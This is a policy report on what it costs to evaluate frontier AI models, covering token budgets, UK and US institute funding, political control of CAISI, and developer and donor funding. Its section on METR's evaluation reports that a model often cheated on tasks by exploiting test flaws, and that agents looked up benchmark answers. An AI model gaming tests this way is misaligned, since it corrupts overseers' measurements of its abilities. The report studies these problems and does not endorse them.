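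Evaluators can avoid paying for repeated attempts that add little. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces a free tool that stops repeating a task once the estimate is precise enough or has stopped changing, and requires more data when the success rate appears to be below 1%. The accompanying paper, *Knowing When to Stop*, describes a trial of the same size as the example above, with 200 items and 10 repetitions. The tool removed between 57% and 97% of the planned runs without changing the overall conclusions. Savings on that scale would reduce the $100,000 to between $3,000 and $43,000. But the trial used public benchmarks of questions and writing exercises, and the savings may be smaller for agents' long tasks. An evaluator who had planned fewer repetitions would also save less.

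### How a small token budget hides ability

An evaluator who limits the tokens per attempt runs a different risk, that the model may run out before it can show what it can do. AISI examined this in its briefing *More compute, more capability*, which MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) dates to 3 July. AISI tracked how each model's success changed as the number of tokens rose, rather than scoring it once at a fixed limit.

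*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper behind the briefing, reports tests of up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. Two of the benchmarks concerned hacking. In one, ten models attempted each of 71 separate challenges five times, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. In the other, five models attempted the 32-step network attack with up to 100 million tokens. The models could keep submitting answers, and on the hacking tasks they were told whether each one was correct. When a model's working memory filled up, it summarised its earlier work and carried on.

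Models solved about 8% of AISI's hacking challenges only with a budget of at least 10 million tokens. All ten models were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. No model completed the network attack with fewer than 30 million tokens.

An evaluation's token budget changes estimates of how dangerous a model is. AISI estimated how long a hacking task the best models could complete 80% of the time, measured by the time a human would need. With 2.5 million tokens per attempt, a limit AISI had used in earlier work, the estimate was roughly 2 hours. With 50 million, it was about 14 hours. The larger budget also made progress look faster, with an upward trend about 60% steeper among models released over the past year. Newer models made better use of the extra tokens, so a low fixed limit hid more of their ability.

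These findings are fairly strong evidence that evaluations with small budgets underestimate hacking ability, because AISI compared the same models on the same tasks. The exact levels of ability are less certain, because with 71 challenges a 50% success rate has a margin of error of about 12 points either way, and because the experiments used one basic set of tools, which another evaluator might improve on.

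On some tests, more tokens barely raised scores. Raising the limit from 16,000 tokens to 10 million added only 0.3 points on a set of medical questions, and almost doubling an already large budget added 0.3 percentage points on one set of coding tasks. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that models gain most where they can search, check their work and correct mistakes. An evaluator need not buy the largest budget for every test if it can find the point where the score stops rising, although finding that point may take an expensive run.

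AISI found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate on hacking tasks by roughly the same amount. If a doubling added 5 percentage points, a 20-point gain would take 16 times as many tokens. A published score is therefore hard to interpret without the token budget used to achieve it.

### Why falling token prices do not settle the matter

Cheaper tokens make any given test cheaper, but evaluators also have to set longer tasks as models improve. AISI found that the tokens an agent needs rise with the time a task would take a skilled person. An agent typically uses millions of tokens on a task that would take that person an hour, and can use billions on one that would take a week. If the token price in the worked example fell by 90% while attempts grew from 5 million tokens to 100 million, model use would cost $200,000, twice the original amount. At a billion tokens per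 attempt and the original price, it would cost $20 million.

A writer for Redwood Research is less worried about rising costs. The writer argues that spending per task has grown because models now complete longer tasks, and that a frontier model working at its 50% time horizon still costs only about 3% as much as a person. At that ratio, ten attempts at a task that takes $800 of human labour would cost $240. This is a good reason to doubt that the cost of running models will make evaluation unaffordable. But an evaluator looking for the limit of a model's ability also has to pay for long attempts that fail, and for enough attempts to measure rare successes.

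Prices are falling for attackers too. AISI points out that abilities too expensive to use today may become affordable while the model is still in circulation. An evaluator who tests only at today's typical spending could miss them.

The other costs do not fall with the price of tokens. If tokens were free, the cheaper version of the worked budget would still come to $780,000.

### When money and access are not enough

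METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 had a problem that a larger budget would not have solved. OpenAI gave METR broad access to the model, including its written reasoning, but the model often cheated on METR's usual set of software tasks, either by exploiting flaws in the test or by using methods the task ruled out. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic tools.

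The result depended on how METR counted the attempts that involved cheating. METR normally treats cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes raised the estimate to more than 270 hours, far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Discarding them gave 71 hours, but left so little data on long tasks that the interval was 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

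When a model cheats on a task, counting the attempt as a success could greatly overstate its ability, because it has not shown that it can do the task as set. Counting the attempt as a failure understates its ability if the model could have solved the task honestly had it tried. More attempts would mostly have produced more cheating. Better-protected tasks or clearer instructions might have helped, but both take expert time.

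METR still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. The conclusion may well be right, but METR's own measurement could not establish it. METR based it on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI also had to approve the post that announced the conclusion.

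The problem extends beyond METR and OpenAI. In July, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Kapoor and colleagues found agents looking up a benchmark's answers online. They also had to discard results they had already paid for because one of their agent programs had been contaminated with test data. They caught such problems by using AI to read the logs. Any realistic budget has to include this checking, because evaluators can't tell from a score alone how the model earned it.

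### A facility and the people to staff it

The largest fixed cost is the secure facility. One of the few public estimates comes from the Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, which proposes a much larger version of CAISI. The memo estimates that the centre would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run. It gives CAISI's funding in mid-2025 as $10 million a year.

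The money would pay for 80 to 150 technical staff and secure computing. Some tests require a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. Anyone who stole them could run the model without its developer's safeguards, so the memo proposes a core facility with no connection to outside networks, built to withstand attacks by other governments. The memo also cites an estimate that 128 to 512 advanced chips would be enough to evaluate frontier models, compared with the 16,000 that Meta used to train one of its models.

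The proposed centre would also research AI safety and give the president emergency assessments, so its whole budget overstates the cost of testing alone. But the memo relies on figures from mid-2025, before AISI published evidence that hacking tests need much larger token budgets. The estimate is roughly $0.8 million to $1 million a year for each technical employee, including computing, security and support, which makes it a useful check on smaller budgets that count only salaries and tokens.

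A centre of that size might struggle to fill its posts. Business Standard reported in September 2026 that Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, said the organisation's main problem was a shortage of talent rather than money. METR had about 35 employees at the time and was advertising salaries of up to $503,000. It has since secured commitments of around $71 million, enough to pay that top salary for about 140 person-years. The federation's proposed centre would need at least twice as many technical staff as METR's entire workforce and would recruit from much the same pool.

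However, a lack of money can make hiring harder. In an earlier appeal for donations, METR also called hiring its central constraint, but said that fundraising limited recruitment to some degree because AI companies were offering such high pay. METR needs people who understand current safety research well enough to challenge a developer's arguments, and many of them could work for the developer instead. Higher salaries may move some of these people from companies to evaluators, while training new ones takes longer.

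Even a well-funded, fully staffed evaluator needs enough time with the model. Some testers told Axios that they now get days before a release instead of the weeks they once had, and that they often share a single connection with capped usage. To finish the long version of the worked example in a week, an evaluator would have to process about 330,000 tokens per second.

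## What governments spend on testing frontier models

The Federation of American Scientists proposed a testing centre that would cost $67 million to $155 million a year to run. The UK already spends about $80 million a year on AISI, which is within that range. The United States, home to most of the leading developers, gives CAISI about $10 million a year.

### The figures

AISI is a directorate of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which funds it from its research budget. DSIT (2025) planned £66 million for AISI in the financial year 2025/26 and £60 million in each of the next four years. Those four years total £240 million, the amount the government had promised AISI in its 2025 Spending Review as part of a £2 billion plan for AI, described in Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. According to a footnote in the department's plans, the money is for maintaining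 current operations. AISI would have had to maintain them in 2026/27 with 9% less cash than the year before, and inflation would have further reduced the value of the flat £60 million each year.

In October 2026 the government promised AISI another £120 million. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) gives no period for this sum, although it spreads £23 million for an institute studying the economics of AI over three years. *Budget Bytes* (2026), a summary written after the Budget by the trade association techUK, gives no period for the £120 million either. If AISI receives the money in equal parts over the three financial years from April 2027, its budget will rise from £60 million to £100 million a year. If the money has to cover all four years of the existing plan, the annual budget will be £90 million.

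Congress funds CAISI through its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. CAISI received $10 million for fiscal 2026, which ended in September, as it did in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. It also has a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for upgrades to government technology. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the loan covers two years, which brings CAISI's funding for this year to about $15 million.

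A bill in the House of Representatives, H.R. 9363, would establish CAISI in law and authorise $20 million a year for it from fiscal 2027 to 2032. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously in June 2026. Its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called the $20 million "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million. He then withdrew the amendment because he accepted that nobody could yet say exactly how much CAISI needed (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). According to Transformer, he also withdrew it because a House rule kept the committee from going above $20 million.

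| Body | Amount | Period | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AISI (UK) | £66 million | April 2025 to March 2026 | Planned by its department |
| AISI (UK) | £240 million, or £60 million a year | April 2026 to March 2030 | Planned by its department |
| AISI (UK) | £120 million extra | Not stated | Announced in October 2026 |
| CAISI (US) | Up to $10 million | Fiscal 2026 | Enacted in January 2026 |
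| CAISI (US) | $10 million | Two years, including 2026 | Loan |
| CAISI (US) | $20 million a year | Fiscal 2027 to 2032 | Proposed in H.R. 9363 |
| CAISI (US) | $100 million a year | Same bill | Proposed amendment, withdrawn |
| AI Office (EU) | No comparable figure | | Buys some expertise under contract |

The European Union is hard to fit into such a table because its AI Office pays outsiders for some of the technical work. Its contract with METR, for example, is for advice on loss-of-control risks, which is much narrower than what an institute's budget covers. The AI Office also enforces the AI Act, so a count of its whole staff would include regulators as well as testers.

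### How budget figures mislead

The statement that accompanied the fiscal 2026 spending law, which Federal Budget IQ quotes, provides "no less than $55,000,000" for NIST's AI research and measurement work. Of that, "up to $10,000,000" is for work through CAISI, so reporting the $55 million as CAISI's budget overstates it by a factor of at least 5.5. Because the $10 million is a maximum, NIST could spend less on CAISI and still follow the instruction.

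Totals for several years are also easy to misread. A column in Mint attributes AISI's position as the best-funded agency of its kind to £240 million from the government in 2025 "and an annual budget of about £66 million". The £240 million is the sum of the next four annual budgets, but a reader would naturally take the two figures for separate funding. The H.R. 9363 figure could be misread too, since it comes to $120 million over six years, which a careless reader might compare with the UK's extra £120 million.

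H.R. 9363 would not itself give CAISI any money. An authorisation sets out what Congress may spend, and a separate appropriation provides the money. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026), the administration asked Congress to cut NIST's total funding from $1,847 million to $854 million for fiscal 2027. House Appropriations Committee Democrats say the House bill provides $725 million for NIST's research programmes. Neither total shows what CAISI will get, since Congress set CAISI's share for 2026 in the statement accompanying that year's appropriation.

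The Senate was further behind. Its bill was still a draft for the Appropriations Committee's own use on 12 November, six weeks into the fiscal year it would fund (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). When funding bills are late, Congress usually lets agencies spend at about the previous year's rate, which for CAISI would mean roughly $10 million.

An appropriation can differ from the amount actually spent. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) shows a separate stage in NIST's budget timeline in which the executive branch reviews the 2026 spending plan. DSIT warns that its published allocations are a guide and may not match what it spends by the end of each year.

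The budgets in the table cover all of each institute's work, so spending on testing alone must be lower in both countries. AISI also researches ways to reduce risks from AI and builds research infrastructure. CAISI develops best practices with industry, tests foreign models and is supposed to coordinate other agencies' work on AI risks.

The broadest spending labels are the most misleading. techUK counts more than £415 million for "AI security" in the October package, but less than a third of this is for AISI. The rest pays for biosecurity and for defending computer systems. OpenAI and Anthropic will also provide up to £200 million in model credits for a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which is separate from AISI. The credits are support in kind, and their cash value depends on prices that the companies set. They could be worth more than the £165 million that the government is putting into its whole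 biosecurity initiative. If so, two developers whose models the government tests would be among the largest contributors to another of its safety projects.

### Is AISI's budget six times CAISI's?

Transformer reports that AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* puts AISI's budget at about eight times CAISI's. Both are right, but they use different figures.

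Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converts £120 million to $161 million, which makes a pound worth about $1.34. At that rate, AISI's £66 million for 2025/26 comes to about $89 million, and its £60 million for 2026/27 to about $80 million. Dividing each by CAISI's funding, with and without this year's half of the loan, gives four possible answers:

| AISI's budget | Compared with CAISI's $10 million | Compared with $15 million, including the loan |
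| --- | --- | --- |
| £66 million (2025/26) | 8.9 times | 5.9 times |
| £60 million (2026/27) | 8.1 times | 5.4 times |

The "almost six" figure requires AISI's higher budget, for the year that ended in March 2026, and a CAISI figure that includes the loan. The one-eighth figure uses AISI's current budget and CAISI's appropriation without the loan. It better compares what each government has committed to spend year after year, because the loan runs out after two years. The gap may soon widen to about 13 times, if the extra £120 million raises AISI's budget to £100 million a year and CAISI's stays at $10 million.

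### What the money buys

By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Congress had given it $30 million in total over fiscal 2024, 2025 and 2026. Even if CAISI had spent all of it on those evaluations, they would have cost an average of at most $750,000 each. Both example evaluations in the previous section would cost more, at $880,000 for the cheaper one and $2.78 million for the one with long attempts.

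CAISI's real average must be lower still, because its budget also covers other work and several months of fiscal 2026 remained. Its tests may still have been adequate, since repeating the cheaper example would cost only $400,000, developers may supply the use of their models free, and some of the 40 evaluations may have been narrow. But the budget can fund few of the long attempts that hacking tests need. At the example's prices, $10 million would pay for three or four evaluations a year with long attempts, and AISI's £60 million would pay for about 29, if neither institute did anything else.

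CAISI has strong access terms for its size. In May 2026 it announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. A spokesperson told Axios that CAISI's 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI continued under updated terms (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*). The agreements allow CAISI to test models before and after release and to do related research. Developers often give it versions with the safeguards weakened or removed. CAISI can also test in classified settings and draw on experts from other agencies, which would be difficult for a nonprofit.

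Transformer reports that AISI has more than three times as many staff as CAISI. Since AISI's budget is five to nine times as large, it probably has more money per employee for computing and outside research. CAISI's small team includes some of the strongest technical people in Washington, among them Paul Christiano, who once led model alignment work at OpenAI.

More money would help CAISI hire, though perhaps less than one would expect from the budget figures. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the House science committee in July that CAISI could use more resources. He said the experts it needs could easily earn more in the private sector, and suggested recruiting them for temporary "tours of duty". H.R. 9363 also caps the number of "critical technical experts" CAISI could hire. Obernolte proposed removing the cap, then withdrew that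 amendment too.

System cards, the reports developers publish with their models, offer another way to compare the two institutes. Transformer found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for its Mythos and Fable models each listed several vulnerabilities discovered by AISI and none by CAISI. This is useful evidence about AISI because vulnerabilities are concrete findings that developers can fix. It is weaker evidence about CAISI because developers decide what to put in their cards, and CAISI's national security work may produce findings that neither side wants to publish.

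CAISI's publications, such as its evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, used to provide a better check on its work. AISI still publishes detailed results, including its tests of Mythos Preview and its study of token budgets, so readers can see how the tests worked and judge what the scores mean. They can't do that with a total such as "more than 40 evaluations," which doesn't show how thorough the evaluations were.

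### Political control of the American tester

CAISI lost two directors in the four months after April 2026. The first, Collin Burns, was a former Anthropic researcher. The White House pushed him out after four days, when it realised that he had worked for the company, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. Some officials attributed the decision to the administration's feud with Anthropic. It is reasonable to be concerned when the head of a testing body has just left one of the companies it tests, but the field is so small that many qualified candidates have worked for a developer.

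Burns's successor, Chris Fall, had served in the Energy Department during Trump's first term. He resigned in July after three months. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). CAISI still had no permanent director in November.

During Fall's short tenure, the White House also took control of what CAISI could publish. It had CAISI remove the May announcement of its agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. In June, officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that the halt was to last while the administration carried out the executive order of 2 June on reviewing new models. CAISI kept testing models internally.

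The administration finished its voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared in September. Members of Congress began asking in August why CAISI's reports had stopped. CAISI had still not resumed publishing them by 8 November, when AP described the arrangement.

The White House has since moved closer to running CAISI directly. In October it planned to bring three of CAISI's senior officials into the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which relays a report by The Information, adds that six months earlier the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had invited both men to help manage CAISI. A White House official said the move was necessary because of poor coordination with the Commerce Department.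 In November, two former officials told AP that CAISI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

CAISI also has a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Trump had signed an order on 29 September telling agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). H.R. 9363 would rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Anyone tracing its budget has to search for at least four names, including the original, the US AI Safety Institute.

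People disagree about whether being closer to the president helps or hurts CAISI. Some argue that it could make CAISI more prominent and perhaps bring it more money. They have a point, because CAISI appears to have had little influence on the US decisions this year to restrict or delay models from Anthropic and OpenAI, even though it had tested at least some of them. Its results might influence such decisions more if its staff worked alongside the people who make them.

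Critics worry that officials could change or suppress CAISI's findings to suit the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told AP that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter that called for secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Secrecy is easy to defend for a full account of how a model breaks into networks, which could help an attacker, but the June instruction covered CAISI's model assessments in general. Results that only officials can see may improve the government's decisions, but people outside government cannot use them to check a developer's claims.

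A government tester can be independent of the companies it tests but not of politicians. Developers do not pay CAISI's core budget, choose its director or decide whether it may publish. The administration chooses the director and decides on publication, and together with Congress it determines how much CAISI can spend. Transformer notes that the Commerce Department's stated mission of creating conditions for economic growth could sometimes conflict with CAISI's concern for safety.

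British ministers have similar power over AISI, because it is part of a government department and has no regulatory powers. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. This gives AISI a good way to bring findings to the government's attention, but it also ties one of its senior scientists closely to the government in power.

Transformer argues that writing CAISI into law, as H.R. 9363 would, could protect it from a hostile administration and make it more attractive to recruits. A law would certainly make CAISI harder to abolish, but Congress would probably need to explicitly require it to publish to prevent another halt to publication. The bill also calls for a study of whether CAISI should leave NIST and whether it needs more authority and money.

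### Testing only what developers hand over

Both institutes depend on developers to provide models voluntarily. Frontier developers have no legal duty to act on CAISI's advice, and the June executive order only asks companies to submit models for testing. In August, five Democratic senators wrote to the administration that a rigorous and predictable process would need a basis in law, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. Their main concern was sudden restrictions on access to American models, but the lack of legal rules also leaves CAISI without a right to test.

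AISI's larger budget did not secure it access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before Anthropic released the model on 1 September 2026. It was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that, by Anthropic's account, no organisation outside the United States had access to the model.

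Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked both OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes a senior US official explaining that "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. The administration wanted time to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. That would be a reason for a delay, but AISI's pre-release work is most useful when the developer still has time to fix what it finds.

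The restriction was partial. AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, and de Zoete stressed that it still had access to some of the world's most capable models. On 12 October the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that weeks of work with the US government and developers had preserved AISI's access to the most powerful models before release. ANI's *Build machines that serve us* reported that AISI was by then evaluating Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Narayan's account is encouraging, but British officials had to negotiate this access, and Washington or a developer could withdraw it again. The extra £120 million that the government announced 11 days later can pay for more staff and longer tests, but it gives AISI no right of access to any particular model.

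## What developers and donors spend on outside testing

No leading developer appears to publish a total for what it spends on outside testing. Donors announce many of their grants, and evaluation start-ups announce how much they raise from investors, but private funding is still harder to track than government funding. Governments publish what they give AISI and CAISI, although the figures take some work to interpret.

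### What developers pay

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives the fullest account of a developer's terms for outside testing. The company offers to pay all its outside evaluators, though some decline on principle. It pays in cash, credits for using its models, or both, and payment never depends on the results. OpenAI does not disclose the amounts or identify the evaluators who accept.

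Those evaluators may not be free to supply the missing figures. Alongside the same account, OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts that class the terms of the agreement as confidential, so an evaluator that signed such a contract would probably need OpenAI's permission to disclose its fee.

Companies that sell shares to the public must describe their finances in detail, but neither the draft nor the public prospectus for Anthropic's planned stock market listing appears to have revealed what it spends on outside evaluation. The draft, which Reuters reviewed, did not disclose how much Anthropic had spent on safety research, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. Anthropic filed the public version on 26 October. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that the company took in $16.3 billion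 in the first half of 2026 and spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure.

In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic states that it and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years "in building capacity in this area", which in context means independent and embedded evaluation. Accenture's press release describes the same sums as investment "in AI safety", a much broader purpose that could include Anthropic's internal research or safety advice that Accenture sells to its other clients. Accenture also cautions that such statements do not guarantee what it will do.

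Anthropic is paying Accenture directly for its work, CNBC (2026) reported, but neither company has announced the fee, so it would be wrong to report that Anthropic is paying Accenture $1 billion to test its models. Anthropic describes direct payment as temporary and would prefer pooled or government funding for evaluators in the long term.

Even so, the money could matter a great deal. Spread evenly, each company's billion comes to $200 million a year, about 2.5 times AISI's current budget. If only a quarter of that money paid for evaluation, the two companies together would add $100 million a year to a field of a few dozen organisations. Anthropic could easily afford its $200 million a year, since half that amount is about 0.6% of its revenue in the first half of 2026.

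Developers also give grants to people who build tests. Anthropic began offering money for outside evaluations in 2024, though it was not immediately clear how the company would share the results with the rest of the industry, according to The Stack's *Anthropic dangles funding for AI model risk and capability evaluation tools*. Anthropic separately set aside $5 million for independent research on how AI affects its users' wellbeing. Grantees also get model access and technical support, and publish their tests for any developer to use. Several developers and philanthropists started the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund in 2023 with a little over $10 million.

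Grants like these pay for new tests, not for an outsider to run one on a particular model before release. Once a grantee has published a good test, the developer can run it without an outsider. The wellbeing programme also covers a subject far from the biological, cyber and automated-research thresholds in the safety policies, so its $5 million should not count towards testing for those dangers.

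### What free model use does to a budget

OpenAI counts free or subsidised model use as compensation, but METR does not. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* reports no compensation but acknowledges access and tokens from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Describing METR's work as "unpaid" therefore means only that it received no cash.

METR calls the free tokens "significant" but does not put a dollar value on them. It uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations. In an older post, METR's founder, Barnes, wrote that several developers were already giving it free access even when it was not conducting a particular evaluation.

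The worked example in the discussion of costs gives an idea of how much such support might be worth for a first evaluation and for a repeat that reuses the human results.

| Evaluation | Full cost | Model use | Cash needed if model use is free | Share covered by credits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short attempts, first time | $880,000 | $100,000 | $780,000 | 11% |
| Short attempts, repeat | $400,000 | $100,000 | $300,000 | 25% |
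| Long attempts, first time | $2,780,000 | $2,000,000 | $780,000 | 72% |
| Long attempts, repeat | $2,300,000 | $2,000,000 | $300,000 | 87% |

When a developer provides free model use, long attempts cost the evaluator no more than short ones. This helps because AISI found that tests with small token budgets underestimate hacking ability. But the evaluator's accounts may give little idea of what its work would cost without the developer's help. With $3 million a year, the evaluator could repeat the long evaluation ten times using free credits, but only once if it paid for the tokens.

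Credits probably cost the developer less than their face value. Anthropic spent 55% of its revenue on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, including training as well as serving customers. On average, $2 million of model use therefore probably costs it no more than about $1.1 million to provide. But if it is short of computing capacity, it may also lose sales to paying customers.

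The effect of a developer withdrawing this support depends on whether it stops the credits or the access. If it stops only the credits, the evaluator can look for someone else to pay. Seven evaluations with long attempts would use $14 million of tokens a year, slightly more than all the contributions METR received in 2024. Donors sometimes pay for computing. The nonprofit Epoch AI received a $600,000 grant for its compute budget in July 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Funders*. At the example's price, that would buy the tokens for six evaluations with short attempts, but less than a third of those needed for one with long attempts.

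If a developer withdraws an evaluator's access to an unreleased model, donations cannot restore it. The evaluator could buy ordinary access after the release, but it would have to test the model with the public safeguards in place and would usually not see the model's full written reasoning. METR has assessed some models without their developers' involvement, including DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. Such assessments are much easier with models like these, whose weights anyone can download, than with the main models of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

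Some tests require infrastructure as well as credits. OpenAI tested whether someone could train gpt-oss, its open-weight model, to become highly capable in biology or hacking. Few organisations outside the large developers have the infrastructure for this training, so OpenAI ran the experiment itself and asked outsiders to review its methods and results. It changed the final training process in response to their recommendations.

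Embedded evaluators receive other support in kind. The six METR employees with access to Anthropic's internal systems also get hardware and office space, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Running a secure copy of those systems elsewhere, if Anthropic allowed it at all, would cost much more than a desk and a laptop.

### What donors give

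METR's funding is the best documented of any specialist evaluator's. In October 2024, the Audacious Project, a group of donors housed at TED, raised about $38 million for Canary, a joint project of METR and the research institution RAND. About $17 million of this was for METR, according to its *New Support Through The Audacious Project*.

METR's 2024 tax filing shows total contributions of $13.6 million, according to CNBC. This is less than METR's $17 million share of the Canary money, so METR cannot have recorded the whole share that year. Adding the two figures would probably count some of the same money twice.

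In August 2026, METR announced roughly $71 million in commitments, which donors made over six months but may pay over several years. If METR receives the money over three years, it will get about $24 million a year, 1.7 times the $13.6 million in contributions it received in 2024. That would still be fast growth, but much less than the fivefold increase suggested by comparing the full $71 million with 2024 contributions.

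Model testing will take only part of the money. METR's *Updates* says the money will also go towards tracking AI systems that improve themselves, evaluating how developers monitor their agents, and investigating incidents. Donors have to cover the staff time for such investigations. Two METR employees and a contractor worked on the report about the Hugging Face break-in without payment from OpenAI.

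Refusing payment keeps METR from depending on the companies it examines, but it leaves donors to cover costs that developers could easily pay. METR and other nonprofits also plan to use their own money to pilot parts of embedded evaluation at Anthropic, while Anthropic pays Accenture, which has about $70 billion in annual revenue.

METR has many donors, including the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. It now refuses gifts made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. In her older post, Barnes wrote that METR was open to such gifts if they did not come from senior decision-makers and made up less than half of its funding.

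METR also receives some public money. It lists AISI among its supporters and earns a small part of its income from its contract with the EU's AI Office. A total of government and donor spending could therefore include AISI's support twice, once in AISI's budget and once in METR's.

Epoch AI depends much more on a single donor than METR does. It lists about $50 million in donations since June 2022, around 96% of it from Coefficient Giving, a large US grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy. The latest grant, in October 2026, was for $22.7 million, nearly half of everything Coefficient Giving has given Epoch AI. The list omits gifts below $70,000 and gives no amount for a grant from Schmidt Sciences, so Coefficient Giving's true share is probably a little lower. If Coefficient Giving changed its priorities, Epoch AI would have trouble replacing the money, whereas METR might survive the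 loss of several donors.

Little of Epoch AI's $50 million is clearly for testing frontier models. Most of it is general support for an organisation that also studies computing, energy and economics, and one $2.7 million grant pays for a public tracker of data centres. Coefficient Giving earmarked only $70,000 to improve FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark.

Smaller donors can choose more specific projects. Founders Pledge, which helps entrepreneurs give to charity, made five grants on frontier AI in the first half of 2026, as it explains in Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026). They came to about $1.16 million, of which $763,000 was for evaluation:

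- FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit, received $500,000 to develop tests of whether models manipulate people.
- Apart Research received $200,000 for a six-month task force running similar tests.
- The EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers, received $63,000 for a public dashboard that lets people compare results across models and developers.

The first two grants support work for the EU's AI Office, which gained enforcement powers over frontier developers in August. Donors are therefore paying for some of the tests that the regulator needs to apply its own law. This kind of funding can achieve quite a lot. FAR.AI had earlier found that Google's Gemini would try to talk users into endorsing mass violence, although it refused the same request when asked directly. Google then built its own manipulation tests and reduced Gemini's compliance rate on such topics by more than 50 percentage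 points. But Apart Research's $200,000 for six months is less than the $300,000 that the worked example allows for four experts over three months, so its team must be small or inexpensive.

Less information is available on Apollo Research and Transluce, which have made no recent announcement comparable to METR's. US nonprofits' tax returns are public and could fill some gaps, but they appear late. In October 2026, METR's most recent return covered 2024. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes independent audits of AI developers, launched in January 2026 and will take even longer to build up a record of returns. Its head is Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

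### Investors and clients

Commercial evaluators can raise money faster than most nonprofits, but their investors expect a profit. Vals AI announced a $40 million funding round in August 2026, almost three times METR's contributions for the whole of 2024. Irregular announced in September 2025 that it had raised $80 million. These sums pay for hiring, sales and product development as well as tests, and a firm can raise them before it has many customers. They reflect investors' hopes for the market and are a poor measure of current spending on evaluation.

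Vals AI's benchmarks cover the work of lawyers, bankers, engineers and doctors, according to its *About Vals* page. Its main business is only loosely related to safety testing. Companies choosing a model to buy may find the benchmarks useful, and some of the methods also apply to testing for dangerous abilities. Most of its $40 million may go towards measuring how useful models are, so counting it all as safety funding would be misleading.

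Irregular's hacking tests are closer to what the safety policies cover. OpenAI lists Irregular's assessment of GPT-5 among the outside work it reviewed before publication, but has not disclosed what it paid Irregular, if anything.

Some nonprofits also do paid work for developers. Epoch AI evaluated models for Google DeepMind and xAI in 2025, and helped OpenAI build FrontierMath. It lists these projects but not how much it was paid. It tries to charge at least as much as industry consultants, so that its donors do not subsidise its clients, and puts any profit into its public research. It also invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares, so it gains when the industry does well. METR, by contrast, does not charge developers for its evaluations.

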